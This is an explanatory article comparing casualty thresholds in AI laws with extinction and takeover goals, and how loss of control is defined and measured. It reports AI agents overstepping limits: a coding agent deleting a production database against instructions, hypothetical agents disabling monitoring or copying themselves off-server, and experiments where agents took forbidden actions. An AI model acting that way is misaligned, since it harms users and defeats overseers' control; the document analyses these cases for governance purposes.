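# Casualty thresholds and extinction goals in AI governance, and how far each can be measured

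## What makes a safety target measurable

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards and company policies that people use to try to control how developers build and release artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, which write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Regulators worry about ordinary harms such as fraud, but also that someone could use one of these systems to kill a great many people, or that people could lose control of one. A rule against disaster on that scale needs a target, meaning a statement of what the rule should prevent.

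Drafters have mostly used one of two targets. A casualty threshold is a stated number of deaths or injuries, often paired with a monetary amount of damage, above which a harm counts as catastrophic. An extinction goal is the aim of preventing AI from causing the death of all humans or a takeover, in which AI systems permanently hold decisive power over humanity, whether or not humans survive.

The best-known statement of the extinction goal is a single sentence, published on 30 May 2023 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two years later, California's legislators instead set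 a numerical threshold in Senate Bill 53, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025): death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The Californian law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027, but Congress had not passed any of its own bills by late November 2026, according to Tam (2026), in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

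It would be a little unfair to fault the 2023 sentence as a poor statute, since its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said it was meant to "open up discussion". People still complained at the time. A professor of AI, writing in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an “extinction risk” ...* (2023), objected that the signatories had offered no tangible scenario and had left readers alarmed with nothing to do about it. He accepted an encyclopedia's definition of "extinction", so his complaint was about the missing path from today's systems to that outcome, not about the outcome being vague.

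### Severity and likelihood

In safety engineering, risk combines how bad a harm would be with how probable it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance for writing safety standards. A safety rule needs to address both. American aviation regulators, for example, require that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

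A casualty threshold specifies how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. California's definition refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of passing the 50-person threshold, without putting a number on either adjective. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, used the same adjectives with a threshold of 100 people. Legislators then halved the threshold but still didn't specify a probability.

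A death count alone does not specify how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

Some regulators avoid the problem by setting limits on deaths and probability together, as one curve. The Dutch nuclear authority accepts an accident with 10 × N deaths only up to a probability of 10⁻⁵/N² per year. The maximum yearly probability is one in 100,000 for ten deaths (N = 1), one in ten million for a hundred deaths (N = 10), and one in a billion for a thousand deaths (N = 100). Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability by a factor of a hundred, so the rule is disproportionately strict about large accidents. On a chart with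 deaths along the bottom and probability up the side, this rule is a falling line, while "more than 50 people" is a vertical line because it sets no maximum probability.

The extinction goal also leaves out an acceptable probability. It specifies the most severe outcome, but "mitigating" could mean cutting the probability of that outcome by a tenth or to nearly nothing. Neither text fully states what risk is acceptable, and they differ in how well anyone could supply the missing probability.

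### Misuse and misalignment

An AI system can contribute to mass death in two rather different ways. Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with the system's help, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot to troubleshoot the culture of a pathogen. Misalignment is the system's own pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, as when a software agent disables its monitoring because the monitoring slows down its task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, sort risks along similar lines. They put biological, chemical and cyber attacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. (Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system; definitions differ on whether they could ever get control back.)

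A death count is the same whether a person or a program chose the target, and some drafters have used one threshold for both cases. California's definition and Anthropic's draft federal bill both cover a model that evades the control of its developer or user, as well as one that helps to make a weapon. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill reuses the figures of 50 people and a billion dollars and applies them to biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer.

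In practice, casualty counts apply mostly to misuse, and AI companies' safety frameworks follow this pattern. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a threshold is crossed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the frameworks concentrate on set categories such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For loss of control, most companies described open research directions instead of the safeguards the graders were looking for.

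Misuse is easier to measure than loss of control partly because it has a baseline. Terrorists and criminal hackers existed before chatbots, so an analyst can ask how much a given model adds to their chance of success compared with the other tools they have, an increase called uplift. The analyst can also break the problem into parts. Koessler and colleagues point to a scheme that divides a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, so that separate experts can estimate the model's contribution to each stage. They contrast such harms, where AI aggravates an existing danger, with "rogue AI" scenarios, where the danger is new and there is no earlier rate to compare with. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the lack of historical data hinders any measurement of loss of control.

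Casualty counts are also an awkward measure of AI takeover. A model that quietly secures lasting access to its developer's servers may kill nobody at the decisive moment. Since some takeovers would leave humanity alive, one could in principle happen without crossing a casualty threshold. For a smaller failure, such as an autonomous agent shutting down a hospital network, a casualty count works as well as it does for a human attack.

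### Compute, capability and risk

If a legislature sets its safety target at 50 deaths, or at extinction, a developer partway through training a model still cannot tell from that target whether to continue. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold that connect the target to this decision.

A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations; California's threshold is ten times higher. Compute thresholds are practical because developers can count operations and forecast the count before training starts. But compute is only indirectly related to harm: more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models make certain harms possible. Koessler and colleagues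 therefore recommend it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise describes the European and former American thresholds as proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for a risk no one can measure directly.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide a novice through producing a known toxin. Developers test for such abilities with evaluations. A capability threshold is closer to harm than a count of operations, but it leaves out everything outside the model, including how many people want to make the toxin, whether they can get access and how well hospitals would cope. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies asked whether an ability *could* lead to a disaster but gave little thought to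 how likely that was. They added that this can make a threshold too strict, since a dangerous ability does no harm if, for example, the people who would abuse it cannot access the model. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found capability thresholds still serving as risk criteria, with the same weakness.

A risk tolerance, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, is the highest probability of a stated harm that a regulator or company will accept. One of their templates is that the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage with a system must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They regard a risk tolerance as the most principled of the three, because it is stated in terms of the harm itself. A regulator could hold cyberattacks and pandemics to the same standard, and could set the limit before any company has a finished product to defend. They also regard it as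 the hardest to evaluate. There are few past incidents, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their systems can do, and governments, who know who might want to attack. A company that must stay below a limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

Koessler and colleagues propose using the risk tolerance indirectly. First, the regulator or company chooses a tolerance. Then analysts build a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm, and estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the tolerance. That level becomes the capability threshold, and after that developers mostly test models against it. Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the choice of threshold but not dictate it.

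Some invented numbers show why this caution is sensible. Suppose the tolerance is an added one-in-10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and analysts believe that ten groups a year would try. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 100,000. If the true number of groups is a hundred, the permissible increase drops to one in a million, and the capability threshold should be much stricter. Analysts could not detect the mistake from the model's test results. The capability threshold has all the uncertainty of the risk estimate behind it, even though it looks firmer.

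Few companies have taken even the first step of defining a measurable risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues gave none of the twelve frameworks as much as 25% on this criterion. The frameworks typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The graders acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field. They also graded written commitments, which may not match what the companies do.

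### Four tests

A measurable target is one whose outcome has a definition, whose probability someone can estimate beforehand, and whose fulfilment someone can check. A drafter also needs the target to lead to a decision. That gives four questions to put to any proposed rule:

1. Is there a definition of the outcome that two people would apply in the same way?
2. Can anyone estimate the probability of the outcome beforehand?
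3. Can an outsider check compliance?
4. Does anyone know, from the target, when to act?

Deaths are easy to measure, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to begin with harms of this kind, so long as they do not neglect the others. Besides a number, a casualty threshold must specify the period, the place and the kind of causation. A twelve-month window would exclude a weapon that takes three years to build. The legal "but for" test (would the harm have happened without the model?) covers a huge number of cases where the model made a marginal difference, so a rule may have to be limited to direct effects. Takeover needs far more definition than a death toll does, while extinction needs less because nobody could doubt whether it had happened.

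The second question is how good the estimate is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when officials use them to compare unlike dangers or divide up money. An estimate is good enough to use in a rule when there is some evidence of how wrong it might be. That evidence can come from past frequencies, near misses (events that could have led to serious harm but did not), or forecasters with a record on similar questions.

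Drafters often conflate checking whether a company kept its promises with checking whether the risk is below the tolerance. An inspector can establish whether a company published its framework and ran the tests it promised, provided the promises were specific, but Stelling and colleagues found many too vague for that. Measuring the risk is much harder. Koessler and colleagues expect that regulators may have to make their own estimates, because companies have an incentive to understate theirs. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens does not help much, and nobody could check after an extinction. If the tolerance is a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the true risk is ten times that, ten years would still pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, against 99% if the company had complied. California's legislators asked officials to favour definitions that outsiders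 can verify and that a developer can apply before training begins, but those definitions determine which companies and models the law covers, not whether a covered model is safe.

The fourth question concerns timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A target helps with this only if someone can tell in advance that a threshold is near. The 2023 statement offers no way to tell. Its supporters could fairly answer that "global priority" guides where governments should spend money and diplomatic effort, but it does not identify a model to stop. Anthropic's draft bill comes much closer. It would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of passing the 50-person or billion-dollar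 threshold. The judge would have to decide how probable a risk must be to count as "foreseeable", and Baker Botts' account of the bill gives no number for this.

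## Defining a mass-casualty outcome

California's threshold of 50 people sits inside a long sentence, and the rest of that sentence does at least as much as the number to settle which disasters count. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic only if it meets every one of these conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
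- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage or loss.
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.
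- None of the exclusions applies.

The Act defines twelve terms, down to "affiliate" and "model weight", but "serious injury", "incident", "cyberattack" and "control" are not among them.

### What each clause does

The Act sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so only extreme cases are clear. A one-in-ten chance of killing 51 people is surely material, while a one-in-a-trillion chance is surely too small. For risks in between, a developer has to decide for itself, and a court may later disagree.

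A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only cause. It can contribute to a poisoning, for example, even though a person bought the ingredients and released the gas. The Act presumably mentions "storage" because a thief might copy a model from badly guarded servers. The model also has to be a frontier model, above California's compute threshold. An attack aided by a smaller model is not a catastrophic risk under the Act, however many people die. The legislature concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose such a risk in future, and that California may then need another law.

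The three kinds of conduct differ in how much a human may be involved. A person can be in charge throughout when weapons are involved, but for cyberattacks and other crimes the model must be acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The July 2025 draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed, was broader, covering a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and crimes with "limited" human intervention. The enacted definition appears to exclude a gang that directs a model to write ransomware and kills 60 patients by shutting down a hospital network. It also appears to exclude a truck bomber who got his instructions from a model, since conventional explosives are not on the weapons list. Accidents can fall outside the definition too. If a model running a chemical plant makes a mistake that kills 200 people,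 the mistake would not count as murder or as evading control.

The most important exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. The exclusion fits the advice of the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). According to the Assembly Committee's September analysis, the group wanted lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that models add to what search engines and other older tools had already created. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but only for information that an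 "ordinary person" could reasonably get elsewhere. SB 53 has no such limit, so an article in an obscure toxicology journal may be public enough.

The other exclusions are narrower. One covers lawful activity of the federal government. Another covers harm from a model combined with other software where the model made no material contribution, which seems to repeat the main clause. A late amendment excluded lost share value from lost property. Because the Act's "property" includes intangible property, a fall in a listed company's share price after a hack might otherwise have counted as a property loss of more than a billion dollars.

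### Where the numbers come from

SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without defining the term or specifying a number of deaths, and it also covered other harms of comparable severity. New York's first attempt, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, set the threshold at 100 people.

Companies and researchers have chosen other figures, some far higher. OpenAI's safety framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sets the threshold in its framework at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governance researcher Jide Alaga and co-authors use 10,000 deaths or $100 billion.

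| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024, vetoed) | "mass casualties", no number | at least $500 million, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and autonomous crimes |
| RAISE Act, New York, before amendment (2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 draft | more than 100 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
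| SB 53, California, as enacted (2025) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended (2026) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI | 100 deaths | $1 billion |
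| Alaga and co-authors | 10,000 deaths | $100 billion |

The Assembly Committee explained the July figure of 100 people by saying that a high threshold would capture only the direst situations. That is a reason for a high number, but it supports 80 or 300 equally well. By September the threshold had dropped to 50, which widened the bill. The committee's September analysis lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but it does not list this change.

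The dollar figures don't seem carefully calculated either. California's July draft used thresholds of $1 billion and 100 people, or $10 million per person. Legislators then cut the number of people to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which raised the ratio to $20 million. If the drafters had meant the two thresholds to represent equally bad outcomes, they would presumably have halved both. The ratio is $10 million per death for Alaga and co-authors' figures and roughly $100 million for OpenAI's. These ratios are rough because some of the texts count serious injuries alongside deaths.

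Three states now use thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars, but New York and Illinois seem to have copied California's figures rather than reached them independently. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, opened negotiations over the RAISE Act by proposing a text nearly identical to California's SB 53. The amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) has California's figures, list of conduct and exclusions, and so does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), traces much of the Illinois law to the other two. A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set the threshold at 100 people, as New York's original did. A drafter who adopts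 50 today gets consistency with the existing statutes, which has some value for companies that must comply with all of them, but should not take that consistency as evidence that 50 is right.

Perhaps the exact number received little attention because it has little effect. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the RAISE Act had the same bar before its amendment. SB 53 has no such ban, but it requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies. The company sets the capability thresholds itself, so the figures of 50 people and a billion dollars mostly determine which scenarios the framework must address.

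A large change in the casualty threshold would change which threats a developer has to consider. A threshold of 50 people includes a poison gas attack in a crowded building, while one of 10,000 excludes most such attacks but still includes pandemics and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's own definition starts at thousands of people, but the company still has to cover the smaller attacks in what it publishes for California. Raising the threshold from 50 to 100 would make hardly any difference, because it is hard to think of an ability that would let someone kill 60 people but not 110.

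None of the nine entries in the table includes an acceptable probability. SB 1047 and the unamended RAISE Act relied on the word "unreasonable", and New York and Illinois later copied California's "foreseeable" and "material". Two developers could both estimate that a model adds a one-in-5,000 chance per year of an attack on 60 people and disagree about whether that risk is material, without either clearly breaking the law. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on their internal controls and their compliance with the framework duties. The auditor cannot report whether the remaining risk is low enough, because there is no maximum probability to compare it against.

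### An attack with 60 casualties

Suppose a man with two years of college chemistry spends several weeks using a frontier model to troubleshoot a nerve agent, then releases it in a railway station. Twelve people die and 48 go to hospital.

The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so 60 casualties may not be enough. With 12 dead, at least 39 of the 48 survivors must be seriously injured. Someone kept overnight for observation with blurred vision may not qualify.

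The model's conduct is probably on the list, because a chemical weapon attack counts even when a human carries it out, provided the model gave expert-level help. Investigators would have to read the chats to judge the level of help. Working out why a synthesis step kept failing sounds like expert help, but suggesting a busy station as a target does not.

Causation is harder to establish. Suppose experts judge afterwards that the man had a 10% chance of making a working agent without the model and a 15% chance with it. If the model never turned a success into a failure, it made the difference in a third of the cases where he would succeed with it: (15 − 10)/15. The model would need to have more than doubled his chance of success to be more likely than not the reason for it. "Materially contribute" is probably an easier test to meet, but a court would have to decide how much easier.

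It is also unclear how many casualties to attribute to the model. Without it, the man might have made a weaker agent and hurt 35 people. In that case, the model contributed to an attack with 60 casualties but added only 25. The Act's wording seems to favour counting all 60, since it refers to contributing to the deaths and injuries, not to increasing their number. The developer's lawyers would argue for 25, and the marginal-risk reasoning behind the bill would give them some support.

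Before it was amended, New York's RAISE Act had a test for this kind of case. Harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The prevention condition is easy to satisfy if an ordinary refusal would have stopped the poisoner. The foreseeability condition is much harder, because few people would call a nerve-gas attack the *probable* consequence of releasing a chatbot, even if they thought it quite possible. The amended definition uses California's phrase "materially contribute" and has no separate test for human attackers, which makes it easier to bring misuse within the definition but leaves the standard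 vague.

One release in one station is a single incident on any reading. But suppose the man had attacked two stations a day apart, with 30 casualties at each. The July draft of SB 53 referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let an official add the two attacks together. Legislators deleted everything after "incident", so a developer could argue that they wanted each attack counted separately. But the enacted wording also allows the attacks to be counted together. It refers to an incident in which a frontier model *provides assistance*, so the weeks of troubleshooting could be the incident and both attacks the harm arising from it. On this reading, a model that helped with one batch of poison has contributed to one catastrophe, however many places the poison reaches.

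Under the statute's exclusions, the developer can argue that the risk never counted as catastrophic if published papers contain everything the model told the man, in much the same form. Papers are less likely to contain a diagnosis of what went wrong with his batch, which is the help a novice most needs. Experts would have to compare each of the model's answers with the literature to settle the point.

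Even if the attack passes all these tests, 60 casualties do not prove that the developer was running a catastrophic risk. Under the definition, the risk must have been foreseeable and material beforehand, and a very unlikely event can still happen. If the risk did qualify, the attack is a "critical safety incident" and the developer must report it to the state. The Act's civil penalty applies only if the developer broke the Act's rules, however many casualties there are. Examples include ignoring its own framework or misleading the public about it. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

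### Harm in many small incidents

Suppose a model helps 200 separate poisoners, each of whom kills three people. The total is 600 deaths, twelve times California's threshold, but each attack falls far below it. Financial losses raise the same problem. If a model autonomously steals $20,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners, it takes $2 billion in total, but a regulator would have to show that the thefts are one incident before counting the losses together.

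Earlier bills left more room for adding harms together. SB 1047 counted damage from a "series of cyberattacks". The unamended RAISE Act had no single-incident rule. It referred to 100 or more people killed or seriously injured through a developer's use, storage or release of a model, so a regulator could have argued for counting the 200 poisonings together.

There is a reasonable case for California's narrower rule. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some connection to a great many crimes. If a law adds up the deaths from all of them without limit, almost any successful product will eventually pass a fixed threshold, and the total will partly measure how widely the product is used. A drafter could address this by setting a time period and counting only deaths beyond those that would have occurred without the model. For example, the threshold could be more than 50 additional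 deaths in a year from poisonings in which a model gave expert-level help.

A rule that counted deaths across separate incidents would be much harder to check. After a nerve-gas attack on a station, the police will seize the attacker's computer and find the chats with the AI model. If there are 200 poisonings in different towns, some of them recorded as natural deaths, nobody may notice that the same model was involved. Some of the poisoners will have used two companies' models, and officials would have to divide the deaths between them. Estimating the number of extra poisonings also requires a baseline rate, which changes for reasons unrelated to AI. A single-incident rule avoids nearly all this work because it excludes harm spread across many incidents, which is the hardest to detect.

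Under the clause on evading control, a model's escape onto outside servers meets the definition only if it poses a foreseeable and material risk of leading to harm above the same threshold in a single incident.

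## Defining extinction, takeover and loss of control

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves "control" undefined but sets thresholds for casualties and damage. A rule aimed at extinction or takeover has no such thresholds to rely on, so its drafter has to define the outcome itself.

### Extinction

Extinction has happened when no humans remain. The definition needs little more, except perhaps a clause about a last group of survivors too small to recover.

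Because extinction means that nobody survives, a rule written only against extinction would not cover a catastrophe that killed eight billion people and left ten thousand alive. The drafter also has to decide which causes count. If a cult uses a model to design a pathogen that kills everyone, AI has contributed to extinction through misuse, and a drafter worried about misaligned systems has to say whether the rule includes that case. This is no harder than deciding whether a casualty threshold should count deaths from a poisoning in a railway station that a model helped someone carry out.

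### A deleted database under three definitions

Loss of control is much harder to define. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". People use it both for a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails and for a superintelligent system that resists shutdown.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in scope, as an incident from 2025 shows. A coding agent deleted an entire production database, the live data that a working service runs on, despite instructions to change nothing. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) applied two definitions to this case. A third, from a US Senate bill, is the broadest.

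Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), that September. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They include acting contrary to instructions and deviating from rules that people have set, so the deletion qualifies on both counts. Only the last item on the list mentions harm, so an agent that reformats a spreadsheet against its user's instructions would also qualify.

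The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and collect data on how likely each one is to be involved in such incidents. Under this definition, the likelihood for any current model is presumably close to 100%, since they all sometimes disregard instructions. The department could measure that easily, but Congress would learn almost nothing from the result. The broad definition does limited damage, though, because the bill doesn't ban models that meet it. The bill requires developers to take part in the testing and uses the results to inform recommendations to Congress.

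The European Union defines loss of control in the code of practice that developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. The definition covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the full wording, which also lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

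The deletion fits the literal definition, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters did not mean to set the threshold so low. The code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports their reading: when in doubt, signatories should interpret the list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

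One lost database is far below that level. But the code's definition concerns the risk that comes with a model, not a single event, and thousands of companies may use the same model. If the model wipes a database once in every 100,000 sessions (an invented rate) and runs ten million sessions a month, it wipes a hundred databases a month, and it becomes harder to argue that the risk is not systemic.

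The deletion is not a loss of control under the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.). That definition requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible", and the report explicitly distinguishes such scenarios from today's misbehaving systems. The agent's user could stop it. Even if there had been no backup and the data had been lost for good, the deletion would not count, because the definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, however severe the damage.

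This wording is new. The 2025 edition, which Stix and colleagues analysed, referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. The two versions differ when people know how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly, for instance if they would have to switch off every data centre in a region where a model has copied itself. The older wording arguably excludes this case because the path is clear, while the newer one includes it. Neither version gives a figure for cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) interprets the newer definition as covering only catastrophic and existential cases, and bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". This suits emergency planners, but a regulator who wants to hear about problems early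 would need a broader definition.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to get past the rival wordings by looking at the outcomes researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and government agencies, and picked out passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They then kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions, which came from the EU code, the Senate bill, the 2025 safety report and an earlier Singapore Consensus. Finally, they checked whether each outcome was concrete enough to put a cost on, using an existing estimate or their own rough calculation.

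Of the 12 scenarios, four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

They rated the 12 for severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set off. From the resulting chart they drew three degrees:

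- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, with a cost below about $1.4 billion. None of the 12 scenarios falls here.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control: damage that is maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction. The remaining four fall here.

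The deleted database is a deviation, and Stix and colleagues do not regard deviations as loss of control at all.

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues chose this figure, the highest of the assessment's economic thresholds, and adjusted it for inflation. The threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million. An AI system that caused $500 million of damage through blackouts would therefore pass the agencies' threshold for an attack on infrastructure but still be a deviation on Apollo's scale. The 12 scenarios don't help to place the boundary, because the least costly involves losses of about $30 billion and any boundary below that would have sorted them the same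 way.

Economic impact is the measure for both axes. The reasoning is that disasters cost more when they hurt more people and when they last longer, and there is decent evidence for this from pandemics, wars and power cuts. Costs are also available in a standard unit. Stix and colleagues convert them to a score from 0 to 100 with a logarithm:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

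Extinction, at roughly $550 trillion, scores 100, and the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62, so a gap of 38 points represents a nearly 400,000-fold difference in cost.

The chart uses the same cost estimate for a scenario's severity and its persistence, so the two scores are always equal and all 12 points must lie on a diagonal. It therefore shows only one measurement, and could not distinguish a model that survives for decades on a few hijacked servers, doing little harm, from a brief accident that costs the same. Stix and colleagues concede that the two quantities are not always equivalent, but think they are close enough for the scenarios plotted.

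Money is also a poor measure of deaths. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed 60 people but did no other damage, the harm would come to $1.2 billion, even at the $20 million per person that California's figures imply. The event would then be classed as a deviation, the same category as an unwanted purchase. Stix and colleagues suggest that later work could instead score the harm to each person's health between 0 and 1, or measure wellbeing. Either would account for the 60 deaths better, but persistence would still need a separate measure.

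The filter for concreteness also shaped the result. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is unusually easy to put a cost on, so it may be overrepresented among the 12. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. They infer from the chart that "loss of control" refers to events above the national threshold, but most of the works they reviewed never use the phrase. The chart shows that people who write about future AI disasters write about large ones. The three degrees are still useful because they let an official say which kind of event a rule is for, but the dollar boundary has much less support.

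### Counting unauthorized effects

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, a September 2026 paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, went the other way and defined loss of control so that a computer can detect it. An agent has lost control if three things are true at some step *t* of its task:

- Its action *a* is not among those its operator has authorized in the current state *s*, or *a*ₜ ∉ *A*(*s*ₜ).
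- The action changes something observable in the outside environment, or Δ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≠ ∅.
- No safeguard interrupts the change.

The agent's intentions are irrelevant, and an attempt that a safeguard blocks does not count.

Researchers can therefore provoke loss of control and count how often it happens. Ying and colleagues ran five models through 1,800 simulated office and engineering tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or migrating a dataset. Long tasks overflow an agent's working memory, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. In some runs, the researchers made the summary omit what the agent was forbidden to do. In some, they also made a forbidden action available, though the agent could still finish the task by permitted means. When they did both, agents lost control in 55% of runs in the main study and 62% in ten further types of task. When the researchers restored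 the prohibitions, the rate fell to zero, even though the forbidden action was still available.

A figure like that could be very useful to a regulator, because measuring it doesn't require guessing the model's goals. Two laboratories can run the same test and get comparable rates, and a developer can find out before release whether a fix has worked.

However, this definition leaves out severity. Cancelling a meeting without permission and wiping a hospital's records each count as one loss of control. It also leaves out how hard it would be to regain control, which is the only criterion in the safety report's definition. Finally, it does not distinguish an agent that defies a restriction from one that is unaware of it. The agents in the experiment mostly broke restrictions that their summaries no longer mentioned, which is a fault in the software around the model and weak evidence of misalignment.

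Leaving out blocked attempts is a mistake for anyone who wants early warning. An agent that tries to copy itself to an outside server and hits a firewall has a clean record under this definition, though most safety engineers would call it a near miss. The definitions divide on this as well as on the deletion itself:

| Definition | The agent deletes the database | A permission check blocks the deletion |
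|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| EU code of practice | Yes if read literally, probably not as intended | The same |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | No | No |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation only | No harm, so not even a deviation |
| Ying and colleagues | Loss of control | No |

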